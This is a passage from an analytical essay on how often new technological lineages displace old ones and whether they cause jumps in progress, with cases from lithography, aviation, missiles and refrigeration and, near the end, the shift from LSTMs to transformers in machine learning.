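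The objection about the number of experts is partly justified. With about one expert per case, one person's opinion often decided how a case was judged. According to the notes to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, King and Baatartogtokh resolved disagreements between experts on the same case in the theory's favor. More experts would therefore probably have raised the number of matching cases above seven, along with the number of leading firms judged to have lost ground.

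### Counting every technology in a market

To estimate the replacement rate, we need a sample that includes the challengers that failed. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010), a working paper that became a journal article in 2011, has the best one. It covers all 36 technologies that firms had ever sold in seven markets: lighting, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording, data transfer and painkillers. The records run for between 53 and 127 years.

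They defined a technology by its scientific principle, which is close to the rule for lineages. Carbon and tungsten filaments counted as one technology, while fluorescent lamps and LEDs were separate. They also treated all magnetic storage as one technology, so changes in disk drive size didn't count as new technologies. Some of their distinctions were finer than the rule's. For instance, they separated mechanical from electrical sound recording, although both cut a groove in a disc or cylinder.

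They recorded two kinds of success:

- A challenger overtook the leading technology on the market's main measure of performance, such as light per watt. About 55 per cent of the technologies, or 20 of the 36, did this.
- A firm selling the new technology gained a larger market share than the biggest firm selling the old one. About 22 per cent, or 8 of the 36, did this, typically about ten years after the new technology took the lead in performance.

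The remaining 45 per cent did neither. Sood and Tellis also defined a third kind of success, in which the new technology's total sales passed those of the old one. They did not analyse it separately because it generally came with the change of leading firm or soon after. The eight changes of leading firm are therefore a fair proxy for displacement, though they would miss a case in which the leading firm switched to the new technology and stayed ahead.

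If the seven markets' records range from 53 to 127 years, together they cover between 445 and 815 years. Eight displacements in that time is roughly one every 55 to 100 years per market, or a 1 to 1.8 per cent chance a year. A challenger took the lead in performance more often, about once every 20 to 40 years per market.

The choice of markets biases these figures. Sood and Tellis included only markets with at least two competing technologies, which makes the rate too high for technologies in general. Also, four of the seven markets are in consumer electronics, where products change quickly.

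The study also ended too early to record some successes. LEDs had been on sale since about 1971, but by 2000 they had not overtaken the other lamps, so they count as a failure. They have since replaced filament lamps in most uses. Sood and Tellis checked for this problem by comparing technologies introduced before and after 1960. Of the later technologies, 12 out of 18 had overtaken the leader, compared with 8 out of 18 of the earlier ones. A lack of time therefore doesn't explain most of the failures, although LEDs needed more than thirty years.

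Sood and Tellis also concluded that established firms were much more likely than newcomers to displace the market leader. Their statistical model estimates a newcomer's chance in any year at about a twentieth of an established firm's. The gap is much smaller in the raw counts, where, by their percentages, 5 of the 17 technologies that established firms introduced led to a change of leading firm, against 3 of the 19 that newcomers introduced. It is therefore safer to conclude that both kinds of firm introduce new lineages about equally often.

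An earlier study by Rajesh Chandy and Tellis (2000) also examined who introduces radical products, in consumer durables and office products. According to Sood and Tellis, it found that in recent decades such products have come mainly from large firms. Chandy and Tellis called a product radical only if it both used substantially different technology and gave customers substantially greater benefits. Because this definition requires both a change of lineage and a large improvement, the study can't show how often one occurs without the other.

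| Study | Starting point | What the researchers counted | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and Schendel, 1976 | 7 threatened industries | How established firms responded | Lineage share, weakly |
| Tushman and Anderson, 1986 | Major changes in 3 industries | Skills that became useless or more useful | Effects on firms |
| Anderson and Tushman, 1990 | Major changes in 3 industries | Skills and standard designs | Effects on firms |
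| Utterback, 1993 | 46 radical changes | Outsiders and skills | Lineage share, after sorting |
| Chandy and Tellis, 2000 | Radical consumer and office products | Size and position of the firm | Who introduces new lineages |
| Sood and Tellis, 2010 | All 36 technologies in 7 markets | New scientific principles | Replacement rate |
| King and Baatartogtokh, 2015 | Christensen's 77 examples | Leading firms that lost market share | Effects on firms |

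### The long life of optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. From the 1970s, many engineers expected this method, optical lithography, to reach its limit within a few years. IBM and others spent heavily on alternatives that used X-rays or electron beams, but none replaced it in mass production.

The expected limit came from a formula for the smallest detail that a lens can print:

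smallest detail = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the coating, the mask and how well engineers control the process. A typical machine of the late 1970s used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres and had an aperture of 0.28 and a k of about 0.8, so it could print details of about 1,250 nanometres. Thirty years later, the best machines used a wavelength of 193 nanometres and had an aperture of 1.35 and a k of about 0.28, so they could print details of about 40 nanometres.

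The shorter wavelength contributed only a factor of 2.3 to the roughly 31-fold improvement, while the larger aperture contributed 4.8 and the lower k 2.9. In a 1995 article on the "unexpectedly long old age" of optical lithography, Rebecca Henderson argued that forecasts had failed because engineers treated such quantities as nearly fixed. The supposed physical limits depended partly on beliefs about what lens makers, coating suppliers and chipmakers could achieve, all of whom kept improving their part of the process.

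Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor developed a similar idea in 2016 by studying ten transitions between lithography technologies from 1972 to 2009. They argued that the speed of a replacement depends on supporting products as well as on the two competing technologies. A challenger is slow to take over if it needs masks, coatings or light sources that nobody can supply yet. An incumbent lasts longer if better supporting products can still raise its performance. Replacement is slowest when both are true.

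As with disk drives, leading firms lost their position even though the technology lasted. Utterback describes a study by Henderson and Kim Clark of five generations of machines for aligning the mask with the wafer, in which no firm that led one generation was prominent in the next. AcaWiki's summary of a related paper by Henderson, *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, reports that established firms invested heavily in new generations but got less from their investment than newcomers did.

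Since about 2019, chipmakers have printed the finest layers of their most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Whether this ended the lineage is debatable. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machines use mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses. The light comes from droplets of tin that a laser turns into hot plasma. Specialists in X-ray optics did much of the early research, and engineers first called the method soft X-ray projection lithography.

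Under the rule, however, extreme ultraviolet lithography belongs to the same lineage. A working principle has to be described in a way that explains the incumbent's limits, and the formula above does so for the older machines. Extreme ultraviolet machines obey the same formula and still project a reduced image of a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. Perkin-Elmer's successful projection machines had already used mirrors in the 1970s. Someone who defines the incumbent as "lithography with lenses" could reasonably disagree, so a careful count should give one total that treats extreme ultraviolet as the same lineage and one that treats it as a different lineage.

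### Old technologies that stay in use

The historian David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of technology concentrate on inventions and so give a misleading picture of what people use. In one of his examples, the world burned far more coal in 2000 than in 1900, though coal seems to belong to the nineteenth century. Armies kept using huge numbers of horses long after engineers had developed the lorry and the tank, and Germany took more than 600,000 horses into the Soviet Union in 1941.

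Sood and Tellis also found that old and new technologies often sold side by side for long periods in the markets they studied. Dot-matrix printers survived alongside inkjet and laser printers, and filament lamps dominated sales for decades after other lamps began to give more light per watt. The lead in performance changed hands more than once in four cases, two in lighting and two in computer memory. For example, gas-discharge lamps lost the lead to arc-discharge lamps, hardly improved for almost twenty years and then regained it.

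Edgerton's examples show that the number of displacements we find depends on how we measure them. A challenger can take most of the growth in a market while use of the incumbent also rises, as with coal and oil. Oil displaced coal in ships and locomotives but not in power stations, so we find more displacements when we define the purpose narrowly. If we counted "energy" as one purpose, we might find none.

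### The base rate

The best available estimate is that about half of replacements come from another lineage, but it is based on changes that researchers had already labelled radical. The share falls if we include more ordinary replacements. Only one of the four changes in personal disk storage, from the 14-inch drive to flash, was a change of lineage. None of the four changes between generations of lithography machines that Henderson and Clark studied was a change of lineage. Two of the four transitions between kinds of electric bulb were.

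If each year's model counts as replacing the last, nearly every replacement comes from the same lineage. Displacement by a new lineage can still be the most important event in a market's history, even if it is a small share of replacements. Sood and Tellis's replacement rate depends less on what counts as a replacement, because they settled that before counting. Their data suggest that in markets that have seen some competition between principles, a new principle takes over about once or twice a century.

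In the AI Impacts data, an average trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance a year of a large robust jump. The rate of displacement in Sood and Tellis's markets is 10 to 18 times as high. If the two samples were comparable, at most about one in ten changes of lineage could have come with such a jump. They aren't closely comparable, since one consists of trends and the other of markets. But AI Impacts looked for cases likely to contain jumps, which should have raised its figure.

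### Whether investment protects the incumbent

None of these researchers recorded how much money went into each technology, so the evidence about investment is indirect. Sood and Tellis found much the same results when they accounted for how fast the leading technology was improving, but they did not report whether a fast-improving leader was less likely to be replaced.

Optical lithography is the best example of investment keeping a lineage from being replaced. Spending kept producing improvements because several parts of the technology could be improved separately, and chipmakers, lens makers and chemical companies all had a reason to fund the work. Investment also kept magnetic disks cheaper per byte than their rivals for decades, but it did not keep them in laptops.

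The two challengers had different sources of money. Flash could develop in cameras and phones, whose buyers did not care how cheaply a disk could store a terabyte. X-ray lithography had no comparable market. Its main customers would have been the chipmakers who were paying to improve optical machines, so it had to beat those machines almost from the start. This is consistent with Levinthal's account of technologies that develop in another use, though two cases can't establish a general rule.

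Heavy investment in a technology can also lead its backers to fund its successor. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC, three of the largest buyers of optical lithography machines, bought shares in the Dutch firm ASML and agreed to fund its research. ASML was already the leading maker of optical machines, and it spent part of the money on their successor, extreme ultraviolet lithography.

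## How a new lineage can overtake without a jump

If no more than about one in ten changes of lineage come with a large jump, most new lineages must take over without one. Kwa pointed out that cars and refrigerators had probably brought steady progress despite their new lineage. Ruthenis's instinctive guess at the reason was that a new approach usually looks promising in theory but works very badly at first. People tinker with prototypes, and the technology becomes worth selling as soon as it is slightly better than the best of the old kind, so performance looks continuous even though the design has changed.

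Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes a similar pattern, in which the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value and later versions improve very quickly. Korzekwa had not rigorously checked how widely this holds. The steam engine fits at least the first part of the pattern. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines and was useful for little else, and Roots of Progress notes in *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) that people were still using horses two hundred years later.

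### The crossover model

Suppose the incumbent's performance grows at a steady rate a, and the challenger's grows at a faster rate b from a lower start:

incumbent = A0 × e^(at)

challenger = B0 × e^(bt)

The two are equal when ln(A0) + at = ln(B0) + bt, which gives

crossover time = ln(A0 ÷ B0) ÷ (b − a)

If the incumbent starts out five times as good as the challenger and improves by 2 per cent a year, while the challenger improves by 10 per cent, the challenger catches up after ln(5) ÷ 0.08, or about 20 years. The best available performance follows the incumbent until then and the challenger afterwards. It doesn't jump at the crossover, but its growth rate rises fivefold, from 2 to 10 per cent a year. Someone recording the best performance once a year would find it about four years ahead of the old trend after the first full year of the new one, well short of a ten-year jump.

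Now suppose that something makes the challenger useless for the job until year 30, even though its performance improves exactly as before. In the table, the challenger's performance starts at 1.

| Year | Incumbent | Challenger | Best available, no threshold | Best available, threshold until year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
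| 25 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 8.2 |
| 29 | 8.9 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 9.1 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.1 |

In year 30 the best available performance jumps to 2.2 times the incumbent's, a gain that would have taken the incumbent about 40 years at 2 per cent a year. Each year of waiting after the crossover adds (b − a) ÷ a years to the jump, which is four years here, so a wait of two and a half years would produce a ten-year jump. A threshold that the challenger passes before year 20 causes no jump. The slope changes with or without a threshold, which may partly explain why Grace so often found jumps and changes of slope together.

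In the simple model, a challenger can only catch up by improving faster than the incumbent, so every change of lineage should speed up progress. But the rate at which computing costs fell hardly changed when transistors replaced valves. The long-run rate can stay steady if the incumbent slows down. For example, if an incumbent that had been improving by 5 per cent a year slows to 1 per cent, a challenger that starts a fifth behind and improves by 5 per cent a year will catch up in under six years. Progress is slow until the challenger catches up, then returns to the old rate.

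The model also describes only the best performance available. What people use changes later, typically after about ten years in the markets Sood and Tellis studied.

### Crossing the Atlantic

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, fits the version with a threshold. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots, when the fastest liner had managed about 26. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts the jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, assuming that liners had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year since the 1840s. If they had instead been gaining about 1.3 per cent a year, the jump is about 100 years.

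The model roughly reproduces the smaller number. Aeroplanes went from a top speed of about 26 knots in 1903 to 106 knots in 1919, or about 9 per cent growth a year. At that rate, each year of waiting added about six years to the jump. Sixteen years of waiting, plus the six-year lead the Wrights' machine would have had in 1903, give a jump of about 100 years. The close match is partly luck, because the growth rate rests on only two points, one a top speed and the other an average over a whole crossing.

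After 1919 the record kept rising faster than it had with ships, by about 4 per cent a year up to 1945. Two more piston-engined aircraft produced jumps of 19 years in 1938 and 25 years in 1945. AI Impacts found no further jump until Concorde in 1973, although jets had replaced piston engines on the route by then. The researchers found no records for the fifteen years before Concorde, but they think Concorde would have been a jump of around twenty years even if they had missed a faster subsonic flight.

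For ballistic missiles, range and speed are tied together by physics. A ballistic missile burns its fuel at the start and then coasts like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the longest distance it can cover is

range = v² ÷ g

where v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover the roughly 1,600 miles of the shortest Atlantic crossing, the missile has to leave at nearly 10,000 knots, and it moves horizontally at about 7,000 knots. A missile that can cross the ocean at all is therefore many times as fast as any aircraft of the 1950s.

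AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the Soviet R-7, which flew in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots, a jump of about 500 years over the previous trend. The speed is uncertain, so the paper checks the estimate against how far a missile can fly at a given speed. To have been less than 100 years ahead, the R-7 would have had to travel at under 2,314 knots, and a missile that slow falls to earth within 300 kilometres.

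Rockets had passed aircraft in speed long before this. The German V-2, which first flew successfully in 1942, had a range of about 200 miles. The same formula gives it a ground speed of about 2,400 knots, eight times that of the record-holding aircraft of 1945. The R-7 belongs to the same lineage, because the Soviet missile programme, which began in May 1946 according to RussianSpaceWeb, built on German technology. American commanders could see that rockets were fast, but air force leaders of the 1940s thought missiles would supplement aeroplanes rather than replace them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*.

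Grace argues that someone watching the right trends could plausibly have predicted this jump. Rocket speed was rising faster than aircraft speed, and the speed a missile needed to reach another continent was known, so the remaining question was when rockets would reach that speed. If rockets had improved only as fast as aircraft, there would have been no jump, because rockets would have crossed the ocean later or aircraft would already have been much faster.

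Such a forecast requires knowing in advance which challenger to watch and what threshold is holding it back. Choosing the curve afterwards can make progress toward almost any invention look smooth, much as a defender of the crowded-field argument could redraw the boundaries of a field.

### Changes of lineage that left no jump

In 1947 John Cobb set a land speed record of 394 mph in a piston-engined car. Craig Breedlove beat it in September 1963 with a jet car that reached 407 mph, only 3 per cent faster after 16 years. According to Lynceans, Breedlove and a few rivals, mainly Art Arfons, then set one record after another until Breedlove reached 601 mph in November 1965. This is a nearly pure case of the model without a threshold. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no jump at the first jet car. The jumps of 12 and 13 years that followed appear only if we split the history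 into several short trends.

The small first step is a little odd, because by 1963 jet engines had been improving in aircraft for more than twenty years. Drivers may have raised their speed cautiously, since nobody knew how a car would behave at 500 mph.

The rules nearly created a jump in the list of land speed records. Officials at first refused to count Breedlove's record because his car had three wheels and its engine didn't drive them, and they accepted jet cars only in December 1964. If they had waited until the end of 1965, and the record books had followed them, the list would show a leap of about 200 mph, even though the cars would have been the same. That is about a century of progress at the earlier rate of 1.8 mph a year.

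Jet aircraft also took over the official airspeed record without a jump. The last piston-engined record before the war was 469 mph, in 1939, and a British Gloster Meteor jet reached 606 mph in 1945. The record had been rising by about 16 mph a year, so six and a half years brought between eight and nine years of progress at the earlier rate. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, by AI Impacts, finds only one jump worth ten or more years of progress, in 1956, when one jet beat another. But the list covers only aircraft that take off under their own power, so it leaves out rocket planes that bombers carried into the air, such as the X-15, which in 1967 flew at more than twice the listed record.

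Optical fibre is the best-documented smooth takeover. The best copper coaxial system, from 1975, carried 274 megabits per second but needed a repeater to boost the signal about every kilometre. The first commercial fibre system carried only 45 megabits per second, but could go up to 10 kilometres between repeaters. Measured by data rate times distance, the fibre was about 1.6 times as good, as we would expect from Ruthenis's guess.

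Copper had been improving by about 11 per cent a year on this measure, so the step was worth about five years of progress. AI Impacts allows for a factor of up to two, or about six years. A chart that shows only the main types of system leaves out the better coaxial cables and the worse fibres, so it gives a jump of 27 years if we assume a constant percentage trend. The researchers found no ten-year jump using a curve whose percentage growth keeps rising, which fits the data better.

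Even a fibre that lost its signal after a few kilometres could be useful, because engineers could place repeaters along the cable. An aeroplane, by contrast, could not serve an Atlantic route until it could carry enough fuel for the crossing.

### Cars, refrigeration and rockets

Some data exist to check Kwa's view that rockets broke the trend while cars and refrigerators did not. Kwa argued that cars of around 1910 were only a little better than horses. Better roads, ships and railways had already been making long-distance travel in the United States faster, so cars probably changed the slope of that trend by less than a factor of two. There seems to be no continuous series on the cost or speed of ordinary journeys that would settle this. The changeover was slow, which is consistent with a small initial advantage. The journalist A. J. Baime writes that in most American towns in 1920, the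 car had not yet fully replaced the horse for everyday travel.

But bad roads or high prices could also have slowed adoption, even if cars were much better once someone owned one. The price of Ford's Model T fell from about $850 in 1908 to about $360 in 1916, roughly 10 per cent a year, and horses can't have improved nearly that fast. So the slope change in cost may have been larger than Kwa's factor of two, even if there was no jump.

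Refrigeration has a clearer record of a gradual takeover. Before mechanical refrigerators, people kept food cold with ice cut from frozen lakes and shipped, in America, from places like Maine. London's first firm to make ice by machine opened in 1870 with a plant that could produce nine tons a day. Kwa said that early machines contaminated the ice with ammonia. In London, at least, many customers believed this, and the belief took 30 or 40 years to fade.

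In the United States, too, Farm Collector's *The Ice Industry* describes a gradual switch to manufactured ice, which began with inefficient machines and left natural ice unable to compete by 1920. Antique Ice Tool Museum's *Timeline* gives 26 million tons of manufactured ice compared with 24 million tons of natural ice by 1914. Warm winters and polluted lakes helped the machines, because factories could keep making ice when a harvest failed.

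These sales figures show displacement, not performance. Kwa expected refrigeration to have had a slope change of much less than eight, which a long series of ice prices could test but tonnages can't. The sales figures still make a large jump unlikely, because a product that was suddenly far better or cheaper would hardly have taken more than forty years to win half the market.

Altitude records, as well as the missile figures, show that Kwa was right about rockets. In 1942 a V-2 reached 85 kilometres, twice the height of the Paris Gun's shells, and AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 120 years of progress. That estimate roughly assumes that the altitude record had been rising by a fixed number of metres a year. If we instead assume that it had been rising by a constant percentage each year since the first balloons, the jump is about 16 years.

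No range requirement was holding rockets back in this case. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, rose about 12 metres, so rockets had gained about 74 per cent a year in altitude, on average, by the time of the V-2. One year at that rate raised altitude as much as about 30 years at the old rate. When a challenger improves this much faster than the incumbent, the ordinary gap between one model and the next is enough to carry it well past the old trend, even though the challenger is only following its own.

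### The sailing ship effect

The model assumes that the incumbent technology's rate of improvement stays fixed, but its makers may work harder once they see a rival coming. Writers on innovation call this the *sailing ship effect*, because sailing ships supposedly improved fastest when steamships threatened them. Cooper and Schendel reported a similar pattern in all seven industries they studied, where the old technology reached its highest stage of development after the new one had arrived.

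If the effect is real, it should make changes of lineage smoother. In the worked example, doubling the incumbent's rate to 4 per cent in year 10 delays the crossover by about three and a half years, and the slope then changes by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5. With the threshold at year 30, the jump shrinks from 2.2 times to about 1.5 times, equal to just under ten years of progress at the incumbent's new rate.

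Researchers disagree about the case that gave the effect its name. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, found that merchant sailing ships were modernised before steam became an effective competitor. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, ran a new statistical analysis of the competition between sail and steam and concluded that the effect occurred. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two supposedly exemplary cases, found the effect in neither, and suggested that it is probably rare.

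It is hard to say when steam became a serious threat to sail, because that depended on the measure. In *From Sail to Steam*, Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau (2025) use records of nearly 70,000 voyages to Barcelona between 1795 and 1915 to estimate that steam cut travel times by 61 to 70 per cent, far more than a marginal advantage. But most cargo owners cared more about cheap and reliable transport than speed, and steamships became practical for long-distance freight only in the early 1860s. The economist Tim Hatton notes that sail was not finally eclipsed until the 1880s. Ruthenis's guess is therefore more plausible for overall value than for a single feature, since a challenger can be far ahead on speed for decades while still catching up on cost.

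Damásio and Mendonça (2022), in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, used the average size of British merchant ships from 1865 to 1914 to test whether steam and sail influenced each other. With an ordinary linear model, they found no influence in either direction. They then sorted each year's growth into five classes, from very slow to very fast, and estimated how the class in one year depended on the classes in the year before. This time, changes in the size of sailing ships followed changes in the size of steamships, while changes in steamship size depended only on their own past.

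This evidence is weaker than it sounds. There are only about fifty yearly observations, and steam's estimated influence on sail (5.5, with a standard error of 2.0) is barely larger than sail's influence on itself (4.7, with a standard error of 2.6), which is treated as absent. New hull materials also made both kinds of ship larger, so growth in one could follow growth in the other without being a response to a threat.

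The best measurements come from cars. From the late 1970s, electronic fuel injection began to replace the carburettor, the device that mixes fuel and air for an engine. Furr and Snow (2012), in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, studied the whole carburettor industry over twenty years and found that carburettors improved in a burst after the threat appeared, which they call a last gasp. INSEAD Knowledge's *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption* reports on a later study covering 1978 to 1992. Firms that kept refining carburettors improved them faster than before, while others built hybrids of the two systems. Together, the two responses slowed the switch to fuel injection by about 25 per cent, or one year.

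Snow's earlier work suggests that not all such gains come from extra effort. As the management scholar Rita McGrath summarises it, users who get the worst results from the old technology switch first. Suppose half of a carburettor's users get 20 miles per gallon and half get 30. If the 20-mpg users switch to fuel injection, the average for carburettors rises from 25 to 30 even though no carburettor has improved. Makers of the old technology also borrow parts and ideas from the new one, which improves the old technology but blurs the line between the lineages. American fuel-economy standards also took effect in 1978, and they would have pushed firms to improve carburettors with or without a rival.

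Even taken at face value, a one-year delay is small. In the worked example, raising the incumbent's rate from 2 per cent to about 2.4 per cent would postpone the crossover by a year.

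## Lineages and trends in machine learning

Machine learning has changed lineage several times. Most of the new methods were only a little better than the old ones when they took over, just as optical fibre and jet cars were. The best-documented changes came between 2012 and 2017, and researchers have had years to measure them. The size of the speed-ups that began in 2024 is still in dispute.

### Image recognition, translation and chess

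In 2011 the best image-recognition programs relied on features that engineers had designed by hand, such as ways of describing edges and corners, and a separate program learned to sort pictures by those features. AlexNet, which three researchers at the University of Toronto entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition, learned its own features. It was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across a picture and adjusts them during training to improve its answers. Under the rule for counting lineages, this was a change of lineage. Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, and banks had used them to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, so they had developed in another use, as Levinthal would expect.

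The winning program in the ImageNet competition got 28.2 per cent of the images wrong in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. AlexNet got about 16.4 per cent wrong in 2012. That was about three years ahead of the trend if the error rate was falling by 2.4 percentage points a year, or about four if it was falling by a constant percentage. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. But the competition began in 2010, so the trend before AlexNet is based on a single year's improvement.

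The first translation programs used grammar rules and dictionaries that linguists wrote by hand. From the 1990s, statistical systems counted how often phrases matched each other in large collections of translated text, and combined the counts with several separately built components. Neural translation, which became competitive in 2014, replaced all of this with one network that takes in a sentence and outputs its translation. One participant in the discussion between Kwa and Ruthenis called neural translation the most recent great example of a new technology very different from the old one.

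The new systems started out roughly level with the old ones. In 2014 three Google researchers tested a neural network on English-to-French translation. It scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100, while an ordinary statistical system scored 33.3 and the best one 37.0. Two years later Google began replacing its statistical system, which it had been improving for nearly a decade, with a neural one, and reported about 60 per cent fewer errors on a set of simple sentences. Google's users may well have noticed a sudden improvement, but researchers had watched the neural systems catch up. This is close to Ruthenis's guess about how new approaches take over.

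Chess programs improved between 1984 and 2018 without a jump equal to ten years of progress, but the AI Impacts data end just as the lineage was starting to change. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which taught itself to judge positions with a neural network and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. In 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced most of its hand-written rules for judging positions with a small neural network but kept its search method, so the older lineage was only partly replaced. The program gained roughly 100 rating points, or about two years of progress at the earlier pace.

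### From LSTMs to transformers

Before 2017 most language software used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. The most successful kind was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in which learned gates control what the summary keeps. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so engineers can't spread the work across many processors. Information from distant words also tends to fade.

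The transformer, which eight researchers at Google introduced in 2017, calculates how relevant every other word in a passage is to each word and takes a weighted mixture of them, an operation called attention. It keeps no running summary and can process all the words at once during training, so it suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

Ruthenis gave the step from simple, fully connected neural networks to transformers as an example of a discontinuous change in design. Others in the thread replied that transformers should be compared with LSTMs, and that even the step from LSTMs had intermediate stages. Researchers added attention to recurrent translation networks in 2014. Self-attention, which applies attention within a single text, and skip connections, which let information bypass a layer, also came before the transformer. The 2017 transformer design combined these with several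 smaller ideas.

Under the rule, the transformer is a mixed case. It works on a different principle from the LSTM, and that difference explains the LSTM's limits. But the transformer's designers developed it largely by keeping the attention that others had added to recurrent networks and removing the recurrence.

Scott Alexander's family tree in Astral Codex Ten has more distant branches:

- 1950s: neural networks
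- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers
- 2010: modern deep learning, which trains networks with many layers
- 2017: transformers and LLMs
- 2022: chatbots, which their makers train further on human ratings of their answers
- 2024: chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers

In this tree, all of today's chatbots share a recent ancestor, but their common ancestor with everything else descended from the multi-layer perceptron is very distant. Alexander uses the tree to ask how far back an AGI would have to branch off. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, expects the first AGIs to use deep learning but not LLMs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks they will combine deep learning with something else. Either system would be of a different lineage from LLMs, but Marcus's would have branched off earlier.

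The list leaves out LSTMs (1997) and the attention mechanism (2014). Adding them would make the step to the transformer look shorter. Because the apparent size of the step depends partly on which ancestors we include, it is better to measure it by performance.

### How large a step the transformer was

The transformer improved translation quality modestly. It scored 28.4 BLEU from English to German, against about 26.4 for the previous best system. The record had been about 21 in 2014, so the gain equaled roughly one year of progress. The gain in computing efficiency was far larger, about 100-fold on this task by Christiano's estimate.

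Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the *compute* (the amount of calculation) needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved every eight or nine months. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 46, equivalent to between one and four years of efficiency gains at that rate.

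A direct experiment gives a higher figure. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same error. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM at an easy target, and 29 times less at a harder target that took more compute to reach. Extending the trend to the size of models trained in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

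The transformer's lead depends on scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites earlier research in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scales. This resembles the crossover model, except that the challenger catches up with larger budgets rather than over time.

Ho and colleagues estimate that compute efficiency improved about 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023. At that average pace, the transformer's 77-fold saving equals between four and five years of progress. But the average includes the transformer's own contribution. Without it, the pace is slower and the saving equals about eight and a half years. Gundlach and colleagues cite a critic, Whitfill, who thinks the 22,000-fold total may be about ten times too high. In that case the transformer would be worth about 14 years, which is above the ten-year threshold for a jump. We therefore can't say with confidence whether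 the transformer was a jump in compute efficiency.

Kwa looked at a graph of how well the best language models predict text and saw basically no jump when transformers arrived. He compared the later trend with a line through the best LSTMs up to 2016 and found a slope change of less than 2. Part of that change might come from a switch between two ways of measuring the error. Kwa's explanation was that transformers could make better use of compute, which people had just begun to buy in exponentially growing amounts.

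The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues fit this explanation. They estimate that at 2023 compute levels, an LSTM would have needed 352 times as much compute to match the early transformer, a lead at least 4.6 times as large as in 2017. Over the same six years, the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, or nearly 5,000 times in total. These figures imply that progress, measured in LSTM-equivalent compute, was about a fifth faster than the growth of compute alone, because each increase in compute also widened the transformer's lead. The extra gain came gradually as budgets grew, without any new invention. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had only about 29 million parameters.

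Gundlach and colleagues conclude that measured trends in AI efficiency depend on the choice of baseline. Measured against the LSTM, efficiency improves every year as budgets rise, but over the same events it shows no progress against the 2017 transformer.

### Scaling laws and small improvements

A participant in the 2025 discussion argued that language models had no smooth scaling laws before the transformer. A *scaling law* is a regular relationship between a model's error and the resources its makers put into it, usually of the form

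error = floor + a × resources^(−b)

The floor is the error that no amount of resources would remove. If b is 0.07, doubling the resources cuts the rest of the error by about 5 per cent. Joel Hestness and colleagues published measurements of laws of this kind on LSTMs in 2017, half a year after the transformer paper. So the switch from LSTMs to transformers did not create the regularity. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the switch did change the exponent b, while refinements to transformers since 2017 have barely changed it.

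The nanoGPT speedrun, Kwa's example of progress by small steps, stayed within the transformer lineage. Its 21 changes, none of which dominated, included a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters), different ways of representing words, less precise arithmetic and a newer version of the programming library.

Gundlach and colleagues found something similar when they changed one component at a time. Most changes saved less than a factor of two, and the savings didn't simply multiply. The individual gains between their LSTM and a modern transformer multiply to 21.7 times, but the measured total gain was 7.9 times. The speedrun avoids this problem because competitors timed each change on top of the earlier ones.

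For 2017 to 2023, however, they attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could account for, measured in doublings, to just two changes, the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. This seems to contradict Kwa's picture of many small sources of improvement. Ho and colleagues also give the transformer a much smaller share of the gains from 2012 to 2023, a little over 10 per cent at the low end of their estimate.

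Scale explains part of the difference. The speedrun and the component tests used small models, where the transformer's advantage is smallest, while the 88 per cent refers to the much larger models of 2023. Ho and colleagues also attribute only 5 to 40 per cent of the period's performance gains to better methods of every kind, and the rest to larger models and more data. Kwa's argument about smooth performance holds either way, but his account of where efficiency comes from probably describes progress within a lineage better than it describes a period that includes a change of lineage.

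### The change of pace in 2024

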